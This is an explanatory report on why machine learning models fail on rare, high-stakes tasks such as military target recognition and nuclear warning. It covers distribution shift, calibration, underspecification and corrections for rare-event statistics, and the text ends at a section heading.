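# Training machine learning systems for rare, high-stakes situations where real data is scarce

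## What makes a situation hard to train for?

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. To separate tanks from trucks, for instance, engineers label many pictures of both and run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function, the model, until its answers mostly match the labels. The method works best where examples are plentiful, but governments and companies also want to use it where examples are few or missing, such as to warn of a surprise attack, recognise targets in a war against an enemy nobody has yet fought, or forecast a storm stronger than any on record. A single mistake in such a situation can do irreparable harm. Some researchers try to get more out of scarce data, for instance through simulation. Others assume that failures will happen and aim for bounded autonomy, in which a system acts alone only within limits enforced by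 something other than the model.

### How a model learns, and what its test score promises

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes learning as selection. Engineers start from a set of candidate prediction rules, score them on examples with known correct answers (the ground truth), and keep one that scores well. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current systems, the candidates are all the possible settings of its internal numbers, often billions of them, and training moves through those settings in small steps. The score comes from a loss function, which sets the penalty for each kind of mistake. Seldin's example is a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. Missing a fire costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm, so the alarm should sound whenever the chance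 of a fire is above roughly 1 in 1,500.

When engineers pick the model with the best score, that score is biased upward. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If enough poor archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Engineers therefore split their data into a training set for fitting models, a validation set for choosing among them, and a test set that they leave untouched until the end. They then deploy the model on cases whose answers nobody knows yet.

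A test score of this kind carries a guarantee. For one finished model and *n* test cases that played no part in choosing it, the probability that the model's true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 1,000 cases and a margin of five percentage points, this bound is below 1%. With ten cases it is 95%, which is too weak to be useful. Choosing among *M* models on the same cases multiplies the bound by *M*, so picking the best of a thousand models requires about 2,400 cases to give the same assurance that 1,000 cases give for a single model.

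All of this assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, in the same proportions. In general, data from one distribution need not show how to predict on data from a different one, a problem raised in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Test accuracy has driven decades of progress in the field, but according to *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024), using it as a proxy for performance in use relies on the assumption that the test data and the data met in use have the same distribution. If the distributions differ, Seldin's guarantees no longer hold, and the test score still measures accuracy on the test distribution but not performance in use.

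The training distribution is the range of situations in a model's training data and how often each occurs. The deployment environment is the set of situations in which the model is used. Distribution shift is any difference between the two that matters to the task, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides it into three types. In covariate shift, the inputs change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In label shift, each kind of object looks the same as before but becomes more or less common, as when the share of approaching aircraft that are hostile jumps at the outbreak of a war. In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, a fishing boat loitering near a naval base is probably fishing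 in peacetime, but may be laying mines a week later if war has begun.

Many models also give a confidence with each answer. A model is well calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of its answers at 70% confidence should be correct. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stresses that nobody can judge calibration from a single prediction, only from a large set of them. To check a warning system that puts the chance of an attack at 70%, analysts would need a long series of 70% warnings and a record of how many preceded real attacks. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be useless. Valdenegro-Toro notes that a model is calibrated if it gives the same confidence every time, equal to its overall accuracy. A war-forecasting model could similarly be calibrated by always repeating the base rate (how often wars begin in the period considered,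 before anyone weighs any evidence), but it would never identify the years when war is more likely.

### Four separate difficulties

Four difficulties can make a situation hard to train for: the event is rare, nobody can test the system where it will have to work, an opponent changes the situation on purpose, or nobody can undo an error. It helps to distinguish these difficulties, which people tend to conflate, because each can occur without the others and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest.

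A rare event is one with few or no examples in the available record. An event that is unlikely for any one person or vehicle may still appear often in a large enough record. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's robotaxis meet "one in a million events" every week because the fleet covers millions of miles. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* (2023), from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that recognizing objects in satellite images takes tens of thousands of labelled images for each class of object, down to a particular model of tank. Reusing a model already trained on other images lowers that number, though CSIS judged that it did not remove the need. Go avoids the problem because a digital copy is identical to the real game, so a program can play itself for as long as engineers like.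 By contrast, the record of wars between states since 1816 holds only about a hundred examples.

Rare events are hard to test for when nobody can stage them. Few drivers ever need an airbag, but manufacturers can test airbags by crashing cars. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made this point about nuclear warning in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Engineers can check an image classifier against ground truth and test a self-driving car on real roads, but Scharre sees no good way to establish even whether a system that estimates the likelihood of a surprise attack is "good at this at all".

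In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Jon Lindsay (2023) revives Parnas's reasons in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first use. He also argued that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them.

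Parnas also worried that the designers had to build in assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day of battle. An opponent who adapts is a different problem from scarce data. Seldin contrasts the weather, which is uncertain but "does not play against the algorithm", with spammers, who do. Examples of spam are abundant and mistakes about it do little harm, but a filter still gets worse if nobody updates it, because senders keep rewriting their messages to get past it. A wartime opponent has far more at stake and can hold a change back until it does the most damage.

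The best-developed remedy for the third difficulty, opponents, is to learn during play, but it fails on the fourth, irreparable mistakes. In online learning, an algorithm repeatedly acts, receives the result and adjusts. The theory limits its regret, meaning the gap between its total losses and those of the best fixed choice in hindsight. But this takes many rounds, and the mistakes made in the early ones must be survivable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most algorithms with such guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and more or less try every possible behaviour. It proves that when some mistakes are irreparable, an algorithm will in general either query a human or other mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The paper finds exceptions, but they require a mentor whose way of acting an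 algorithm could learn if every mistake were recoverable.

### Five cases compared

| Case | Examples on record | Testing in real conditions | Opponent | One serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Very many; events rare for one car are common for a fleet | Yes, on public roads | Hardly any | Can kill; the operator can then withdraw and correct the fleet |
| Hurricane forecasting | Many ordinary storms, few or no record-breaking ones | Yes, each season, for the storms that come | None | Can cost lives; forecasters can correct the model before the next storm |
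| Target recognition in a war under way | Growing daily, from one theatre and one enemy | Yes, at the front, though ground truth may be slow or uncertain | Constant: camouflage, decoys, new equipment | Kills the wrong people; engineers can correct the model afterwards |
| War between powers that have not yet fought | None of that war | Only parts of it, on ranges and in exercises | Yes, with some measures held back until war | May lose a campaign or widen the war |
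| Warning of a nuclear attack | No missile attack; many false alarms | No, for a real attack | Yes, with every reason to hide or mislead | May destroy whole countries, whether the error is a miss or a false alarm |

Self-driving is the easiest of the five, but it still produces surprises. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and the company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than for comparable human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 5 November three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrections, which evidently weren't enough. On 11 November the state barred the driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo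 says nobody was hurt. The 270 million miles had not covered road works well enough, but the failure was easy to see, and regulators could take the cars off the freeway while engineers worked on it.

Forecasters can check their predictions against the storm itself within days, so their problem is limited to storms outside the historical record. An army at war can also correct its systems, but its mistakes do more harm, and the corrections may not carry over to the next war. Project Maven, the US military's programme for recognising objects in drone video, collected a large set of labelled video from Africa and the Middle East. A former official told CSIS that the system worked well under clear desert skies but less well over snow. Some data can be collected only in wartime, which is why Russian officials have called the war in Ukraine their best opportunity yet to collect data on NATO equipment.

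Nuclear warning is the worst case in every column, including the last, on unequal errors. The fire alarm could handle unequal errors by weighting each according to its harm and sounding at the slightest suspicion, because a false alarm does little harm. Nuclear forces face what Scharre calls the "always/never dilemma", in which the weapons must always work on an authorised order and must never go off without one. Making a warning system more sensitive lowers the risk of one catastrophe but raises the risk of the other.

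### Tasks that suit machine learning and tasks that do not

Scharre argues that AI makes sense for tasks where people have or can create good data on what good performance looks like, and where they have a clear way to measure it. Driving is hard, but it meets both conditions. Companies can collect a great deal of driving data, add to it with simulation and test on real roads, and "don't get into accidents" is a usable measure of success.

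In Scharre's military example, a drone camera shows a person in a dark alley holding what could be a rifle or a rake. Engineers can gather images in different light and from different angles, and Scharre expects that a model could become better than people at telling the two apart. It is much harder to judge whether a person with a rifle is an enemy combatant, because civilians in that area may carry rifles against bandits, and somebody with a shovel may have just buried a bomb. More pictures of rifles will not solve this problem, called concept shift, in which the right answer for the same picture changes from place to place.

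Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, pointed out that large language models bring a lot of background knowledge, including some sense of the stakes and of how a nuclear strike would be likely to unfold. She asked whether they might therefore judge a doubtful warning as well as a careful officer would. "They might, maybe," Scharre replied, and asked how reliably. Reliability seems the right thing to ask about. A model with no attack in its training data could still reason its way to the correct answer, but nobody could establish in advance how often it would, and a commander needs to know that when deciding whether to rely on it.

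Lindsay argues that the difficulty depends more on the conditions around a task than on the task itself. In this analysis, a decision requires data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes the other three more valuable, especially data and judgement about what to aim for. Data and judgement both depend on institutions: shared technical standards, enforceable contracts, and organisations that agree on what they want. Commercial AI developed with these in place, along with plentiful data and many repeated trials. War offers few trials, and no court can enforce agreements between the parties. The enemy lies, and even one side's own services and ministries may disagree about the aim.

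Lindsay adds a point from the theory of why wars start. Fighting is so destructive that two sides that agreed about their relative strength and interests would normally prefer a deal. If war breaks out anyway, at least one of them had probably misjudged these. Wars are therefore disproportionately cases that informed people got wrong. This is a good reason to distrust a model that forecasts whether a war will begin or who will win it, but a much weaker reason to distrust one that identifies vehicles in photographs.

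Lindsay also checks war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning:

- inputs and outputs are well defined;
- large sets of examples exist, or people can create them;
- goals and feedback are clear;
- the task needs no long chains of reasoning from background knowledge or common sense;
- nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision;
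- some error is tolerable;
- the thing to be learned does not change quickly;
- the job takes no special dexterity.

Only the tolerance for error looks easier to meet in war, though Lindsay makes exceptions for nuclear operations and hostage rescue. Some of the other conditions on the list matter less now. Models can manage long chains of reasoning in mathematics and programming, and software that reads radar returns does not need dexterity. The conditions about examples, feedback and stability remain as important as before, and a war between new opponents violates all of them.

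Lindsay argues that military AI can still work where an organisation has made a problem stable and well defined, and that logistics, administration and intelligence have plenty of such problems. Maven is an example, with 400 people a year labelling imagery. The argument has more trouble explaining a case described by CSIS, in which two Ukrainian volunteers built a tool for finding camouflaged targets within weeks, during the war and without a comparable organisation behind them. They worked directly with soldiers at the front, who told them what to fix. Once fighting has started, developers can evidently get feedback on a narrow task as quickly as they would in a commercial setting.

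## Why does a model that passes its tests fail in the field?

When a model is deployed in conditions that differ from its training data, it may lose almost none of its accuracy or most of it. The loss depends largely on which cues the model picked up in training, and ordinary tests rarely reveal those cues.

### What training rewards

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its average error on the examples supplied. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates this with a curve fitted through scattered points. The curve stays near the truth where the points are close together. In a wide gap there are no points to constrain it, so a flexible curve can stray far from the truth while still giving an answer at every position. A neural network that processes pictures is a very flexible curve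 of this kind, with one input for each pixel.

Training does not separate what makes an answer correct from whatever else happens to go with it. If photographers took every tank picture under cloud and every truck picture in sunshine, a model could get a perfect score by measuring the brightness of the sky. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut works on the test set as well as the training data because engineers usually make the test set by holding back part of the same collection.

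*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious spots. The ink was a good cue. The doctor who drew it may have known things that the picture did not show, so a model had to use the ink to get the best possible score. But a clinic wants the model's prediction before a doctor has formed an opinion, when there is no ink. More pictures from the same hospitals would only have reinforced the shortcut.

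Language models take shortcuts too. The web has many versions of a riddle in which a surgeon turns out to be a boy's mother, which listeners miss because they assume the surgeon is a man. Stadelmann describes giving a reasoning model a version in which the surgeon is explicitly the boy's father. The model still answered that the surgeon was the mother, which was the right answer for almost every similar text in its training data.

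A good score can also mislead even when the field data resemble the test data, if the test measures something other than what the user cares about. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that is right on 95% of image patches. Some items take 30 patches to cover. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on such an item is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 78.5%.

### What changes between the test and the field

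Covariate, label and concept shift harm a model in different ways and need different fixes. Here, *x* is an input, such as a picture, and *y* is the correct answer.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the link from input to answer, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. For example, pictures of tanks may now show them in snow, but the correct label is still "tank". This shift would not harm a model that had learned the true link for every input, but real models learn it only for the kinds of input in their training data. Adding labelled pictures from the new setting therefore usually helps.

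In label shift, only the share of each class, $p(y)$, changes. Suppose a model correctly identifies 99% of friendly aircraft and 60% of hostile ones. In peacetime, when one aircraft in a hundred is hostile, it is right 98.6% of the time. If war raises the hostile share to 30%, the same model is right 87.3% of the time. Engineers who know the new shares can adjust the model's confidences with simple arithmetic, without retraining, but they are unlikely to know those shares when a war breaks out.

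Concept shift changes $p(y|x)$ itself, the relationship between inputs and labels, so even a perfect model of the old relationship gives wrong answers, and more old data cannot help. An ordinary database can become outdated in the same way. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reported in March that the building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. Former military officials blamed outdated data maintained by people, not AI, though the Pentagon had not yet given lawmakers an official explanation. If the former officials are right, the correct label for those coordinates had changed years earlier and nobody had updated the record.

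A single average can hide any of these shifts. Suppose a vehicle recogniser is right on 95% of desert images and 30% of snow images, and 98% of the test set is desert. Its score is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 30%, or 93.7%. That figure is correct for a force that spends 98% of its time in the desert, but it doesn't predict performance in a winter war, where the model would be wrong on 70% of images.

Reporting the snow images separately would expose the problem but measure it only roughly. A test set of 1,000 images would contain 20 of them. With 20 cases, the formula in the previous section gives 95% confidence only that the true error rate is no more than about 27 percentage points above the measured one.

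### How much error a shift can add

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound on a model's error in a new setting:

$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$

Here *h* is the model, *S* (the source) is the training distribution and *T* (the target) is the deployment environment. The term on the left is the model's error rate in the field, and the first term on the right is its error rate on the training distribution.

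The divergence, *d*, measures how far apart the source and target distributions are for this type of model. Two candidate models may disagree with each other more often on one distribution than on the other, and *d* is twice the largest such gap in disagreement rates across all pairs of candidates. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single candidate achieves.

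Suppose the model errs on 2% of source cases, half the divergence is 30%, and λ is 5%. The bound on its error in the field is then the sum, 37%. To derive this, suppose λ consists of the best shared model's 2% error on source cases and 3% error on field cases. The deployed and shared models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 4% of source cases. Their disagreement rate can be at most 30 points higher in the field, or 34%. The shared model is wrong on 3% of field cases, so the deployed model can be wrong on at most 37%.

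This is an upper bound, so the true error might still be close to 2%. In practice the terms can easily add up to more than 100%, which makes the bound useless as a limit. It is more valuable for separating what engineers can measure from what they cannot. They can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, such as sensor recordings from the field, because counting disagreements between two models does not require knowing which is right.

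The last term, λ, is an error rate, so nobody can compute it without the correct answers. In the previous section's example of fishing boats near a naval base, radar tracks from the week before the war and the week after it starts may look exactly alike, which would make the measured divergence zero. If the right answer for a loitering boat has meanwhile changed from "fishing" to "laying mines", any model that was right before is now wrong, and λ is large. Only somebody who boards the boats or finds the mines can discover this. Before a war starts, nobody has even unlabelled recordings of it, so the 2% is the only one of the three numbers available.

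### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose a second recogniser in the desert example is right on 94% of desert images and 80% of snow images. It also scores 93.7% on the same test set. It would be far better than the first in a winter war, but an engineer comparing the two scores would have no reason to choose it.

A training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, a problem D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. They trained a standard image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets details such as the model's starting values. The 50 models averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

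The shift caused the 56-point drop, which affected all the copies. The wider spread was due to underspecification. Some copies did noticeably better than others on pixelated pictures, and it was impossible to tell which from their ordinary scores. The effect also depended on the type of change. When the researchers altered the brightness instead, the copies averaged 60.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3.

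D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the fifth. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but by the researchers' calculation the smaller sample does not easily explain the difference.

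Underspecification may be easier to fix by better testing than the surgical ink problem. The ink meant that the model with the best test score was bound to be wrong in the clinic. With the retinal cameras, a good model may exist among those that scored equally well, and a test that resembles the field could find it. Underspecification should also worry anyone who routinely updates military software. A retrained version can pass the same acceptance test as its predecessor and still behave differently with an unfamiliar sensor, so a good field record does not automatically carry over.

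### Three military examples

The best-known military case is a trial of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described in a 2021 talk. The news site Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers first gave the program data from a sensor used to search for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. They then gave it data from a different sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that on the second sensor's data the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

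This was covariate shift, because the images changed but what counted as a missile did not. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so Simpson's account does not show which of them caused the drop in accuracy. Simpson also did not give the number of images, so the 25% figure is good evidence that accuracy collapsed, but not of exactly how far it fell. Air Force Times later described the figure as accuracy "in real conditions", which is an overstatement because it came from an experimental trial.

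The model's 90% confidence is arguably more alarming than its 25% accuracy. A user can work with a model that is right a quarter of the time if it also reports low confidence, but this one had learned when to be confident only from oblique views from one sensor. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Better data may be hard to get, since pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are far harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians from every angle.

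The figures for Maven are firmer, though they come second-hand from *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of a 2024 Bloomberg investigation. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data was skewed towards deserts, and its success rate fell in other terrain. Bloomberg also published Pentagon data in which the rate was below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. This fits what a former official told CSIS about snow, and it is a real counterpart to the imaginary recogniser's 30%.

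These figures describe Maven as it was in 2024. Air Force Times repeated them in the present tense in March 2026, but by then the system had changed a good deal. It combined satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and used Anthropic's Claude model to help rank targets. That same month, the Pentagon made Maven an official programme and pushed every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September. Decisions about the current system require up-to-date figures, broken down by terrain and weather.

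The Finnish Navy's sonar project failed at an earlier stage. Minehunters search the seabed with side-scan sonar, which builds a picture from echoes, and in the rocky Baltic an operator has to pick out mines from a lot of clutter. *Deep Mix* (Vasankari, Borzyszkowski and colleagues, 2025) tried to automate the first pass, using 1,299 images of mines, mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks. The best system combined three models and learned how much weight to give each. It reached 73.29% accuracy after the researchers merged mines and mine-like objects into one class, as the navy does in practice.

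The team divided the images into ten parts, tested the system on each part after training it on the other nine, and averaged the results. This makes good use of a small collection, but every test image came from the same collection as the training images. The 73% therefore doesn't measure how well the system would do in another sea or with another sonar. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate rocks mistaken for mines, which waste divers' time, from the more dangerous error of mistaking a mine for a rock.

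*War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a later doctoral thesis, judged the models too unreliable for operational use. There were too few images, and they came from a post-processing system that had reduced their resolution and recorded the objects' positions imprecisely. Studies with cleaner or synthetic sonar data had reported higher accuracy, but their scores may reflect easier data rather than better models. The navy's operators had been labelling mines for years, but their systems did not store the labels in a form that engineers could use.

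### Does broad pretraining solve the problem?

All three systems learned their task from fairly narrow data. Many developers now start from a foundation model, which someone else has trained on a huge and varied dataset, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of their own examples. Of the companies Vasankari met during ten days in Ukraine in July 2025, all those developing automatic tracking and engagement used this approach or a similar one. If the original dataset already includes snow, smoke and every camera angle, very little in the field should be new to the model.

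Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned to match pictures with captions from about 400 million examples, and it did far better than older models on sketches, paintings and other unusual images. It might have learned something general about objects, or it might just have seen many sketches in training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) supports the first explanation. It retrained the model without the training images that most resembled the test images and found that it performed almost as well.

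Some of the same researchers later found a flaw in that argument. They had removed close matches to the test pictures, but at least 11 million other drawings and paintings remained in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built a classifier to filter out artwork of every kind and trained new CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each.

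| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings, paintings and other artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by artwork | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The photograph-only model did as well as the others on photographs but less than half as well on artwork. Adding more photographs, from 4 million images up to 57 million, did not close the gap. At each size, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on most of the artwork tests as models trained on an ordinary web sample of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that much of CLIP's apparent robustness came from having artwork in its training data.

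A model can still fail on a picture when its pretraining data included similar ones. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly CLIP associated each test picture with the correct caption before any fine-tuning, then tested models fine-tuned on other kinds of picture. Accuracy was close to perfect where the association had been strong, but could be almost zero where it had been weak. Some of the weakly associated pictures may be hard for any model. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining has already taught, whereas an army with a few hundred pictures of a new vehicle hopes fine-tuning will teach the model something new.

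Training on more varied images does, however, give a model some protection against kinds of picture it has never seen. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on several styles of image and tested them on a style held back from training. They did better on the missing style than models trained only on natural photographs or on fewer styles. The photograph-only models also recognised some artwork, but much less of it.

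Pretraining a model on the kind of images it will see in the field may not make it more reliable there. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 image encoders on satellite images. An encoder is the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers for a later stage to classify. Some of the encoders had learned from satellite and aerial pictures, others from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The two groups were equally accurate and equally well calibrated on clean images, and the satellite-trained encoders were no more stable under simulated cloud and other degradation.

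The satellite-trained models were also more overconfident. On two data sets of ordinary colour images under fairly heavy cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 2 percentage points to 44 for the satellite-trained group and to 25 for the other. The team attributes this to cloud changing the satellite encoders' output less, even though it destroyed just as much useful information. The later stage therefore received normal-looking numbers and gave its usual confident answer. This matches the Air Force result, but comes from a controlled experiment on models with far broader training.

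Ranking models by their scores on clean data is a poor way to choose one for bad conditions. Lehmann and colleagues found that the ranking on clean images predicted little of the ranking under moderately severe degradation. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) compared fully fine-tuned models across several real shifts in satellite data, and no model ranked first on more than two of them.

Performance sometimes drops only slightly when new data differ from the training data. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests models that make predictions from tables of data, such as credit records. All of them did worse under this kind of shift, but the models pretrained on real data lost only about 0.019 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These models did best under shift because they started with higher scores,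 and they lost at least as much as models pretrained on artificial data.

None of these experiments tested the largest general models of late 2026, which can reason about an unfamiliar picture in addition to matching it to familiar ones. Such a model might identify an unfamiliar vehicle from its wheels and launch tubes, but it has become harder to measure how often it does so. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals or hidden assumptions of the task change. Developers of the leading commercial models seldom disclose their pretraining data, so an army that tests one on published photographs of Russian launchers may be testing its memory. Equipment that an enemy has kept hidden will be missing from both the pretraining data and the test.

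## Why is it hard to learn from events that almost never appear in the data?

A model can perform poorly on rare events even when the deployment environment matches the training data exactly. Suppose an event happens in one in a million cases and engineers have ten million records. They can expect about ten events, though they could get five or fifteen by chance. A model that always predicts "no event" is right 99.9999% of the time on these records and misses every event.

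Training does little to move a model away from that answer. Each step usually takes a batch of records, perhaps 1,000, and calculates the gradient, which shows how to change the model's internal numbers to reduce its error on that batch. With one event per million records, the chance that a batch holds no event is $(1-10^{-6})^{1000}$, or 99.9%. One pass through all ten million records takes 10,000 steps, and only about ten of them involve an event.

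### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, prove a simple version of this problem. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data, and it varies from batch to batch. Liu and Feng consider a case where the contributions of ordinary records are typically as large as those of events but average to zero, so they add noise but no information. The variance of the estimate is then at least 1/*p* times what it would be without those contributions, where *p* is the share of records that are events, so with one event per million records it is at least a million times as large.

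Liu and Feng call this growth exponential, but only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. An event ten times rarer makes the factor ten times larger. The assumptions are also idealised, because in a real classifier ordinary records carry some information, mainly that "no event" is usually correct. Liu and Feng still expect the result to hold approximately, especially early in training, when the model's internal numbers are close to random.

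One response is to train only on the informative records, which requires someone to decide which ones those are. In a 2022 version of the paper, Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone are not enough. A driving model also needs near misses, in which the car avoided a crash. Much of the recording before a crash is also ordinary driving. For war, the near misses would be crises that ended without fighting.

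Learning from a few events is harder when each has many variables. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are more than a million possible combinations, and ten events cover at most ten of them. A new event is therefore likely to differ from all the previous ones. It is also hard to tell which facts matter. Among 1,000 irrelevant facts, each true half the time, about one will be true of all ten events by chance, and a model may treat it as a warning sign.

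### Giving the few events more weight

A cost-sensitive loss counts some mistakes more heavily than others, as in Seldin's fire alarm. Engineers could count each event a million times, so that the ten events together matter as much as all the other records. But this doesn't make the information about the events any clearer. In batches of 1,000 records, the total event weight averages 1,000 per batch, but nearly all batches have a weight of zero and about one in a thousand has a weight of a million. The standard deviation is about 32 times the average.

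That ratio is the same without the weights, but the updates from rare events are then too small to matter much. Multiplying the weight by a million multiplies the variance of the events' contribution by a trillion, so a single record can undo many earlier training steps.

Oversampling repeats the rare events until every batch has plenty of them. If there are only ten events and they fill half of a 1,000-record batch, each appears about 50 times, and a flexible model can memorise them. Undersampling discards ordinary records, which loses information about normal conditions. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) list both drawbacks in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*. According to Liu and Feng, the usual remedies handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to one, while the imbalance in safety-critical driving data often exceeds a million to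 one.

Rebalancing also damages calibration, because a model trained on data in which half the cases are events overestimates how likely events are. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) showed that oversampling and undersampling both had this effect on logistic regression, a simple model that is standard in medicine. Users who want to miss fewer events can often leave the training data unchanged and raise the alarm at a lower predicted probability.

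Results for more complex models are mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026), a paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites one study in which a more varied form of oversampling improved the detection of rare deaths. In another study it cites, resampling seemed to help some algorithms tell cases apart but often left them poorly calibrated, predicting too many events.

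### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Logistic regression allows an exact correction for the distortion. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the sum into a probability. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses the model to study war. Its data set had a record for every pair of countries in each year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of the 303,814 records were for pairs at war. Many pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, have so little to do with each other that their records are almost worthless for studying war.

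King and Zeng advise researchers to keep all the wars, add a random sample of peaceful pairs (usually no more than two to five times as many), and spend the effort saved on better measurements. The sample then exaggerates how common war is, but only the intercept needs correcting:

$\beta_0^{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\beta}_0 - \ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)\left(\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}\right)\right]$

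Here $\hat{\beta}_0$ is the intercept estimated from the sample, τ is the true share of events and $\bar{y}$ is their share in the sample. If half the sample consists of events and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the bracket equals 999 × 1, and its natural logarithm is about 6.9. Subtracting 6.9 from the intercept turns an estimated probability of 50% into 0.1%, and one of 90% into about 0.9%.

The correction does not change how the model ranks cases, so it cannot help if the ranking is poor. It also requires knowing τ. King and Zeng describe an alternative that weights the records during fitting, which is more robust if the model's form is wrong but slightly less efficient if it is right.

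Even with a representative sample, logistic regression tends to underestimate rare events. A handful of events rarely includes the mildest conditions under which the event can happen, so the model draws its boundary too far towards the extreme. King and Zeng offer a second correction for this. In a simplified case, they estimate the bias in the intercept as

$\frac{\bar{\pi} - 0.5}{n\bar{\pi}(1-\bar{\pi})}$

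where *n* is the number of records and $\bar{\pi}$ the average probability of the event. For rare events, this is close to −0.5 divided by the number of events. With ten events the bias is −0.05, which makes the estimated probabilities about 5% too low in relative terms, whether there are ten thousand peaceful records or ten million.

Chance causes more error than bias. The standard error of the intercept in the same case is about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, so the true rate could plausibly be about half the estimate or nearly double it. No formula can remove this uncertainty. King and Zeng's 1,042 records of war reduce it less than 1,042 separate wars would, because the method treats every record as independent, and a two-year war of three countries against four produces 24 records.

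### Filtering out ordinary cases in stages

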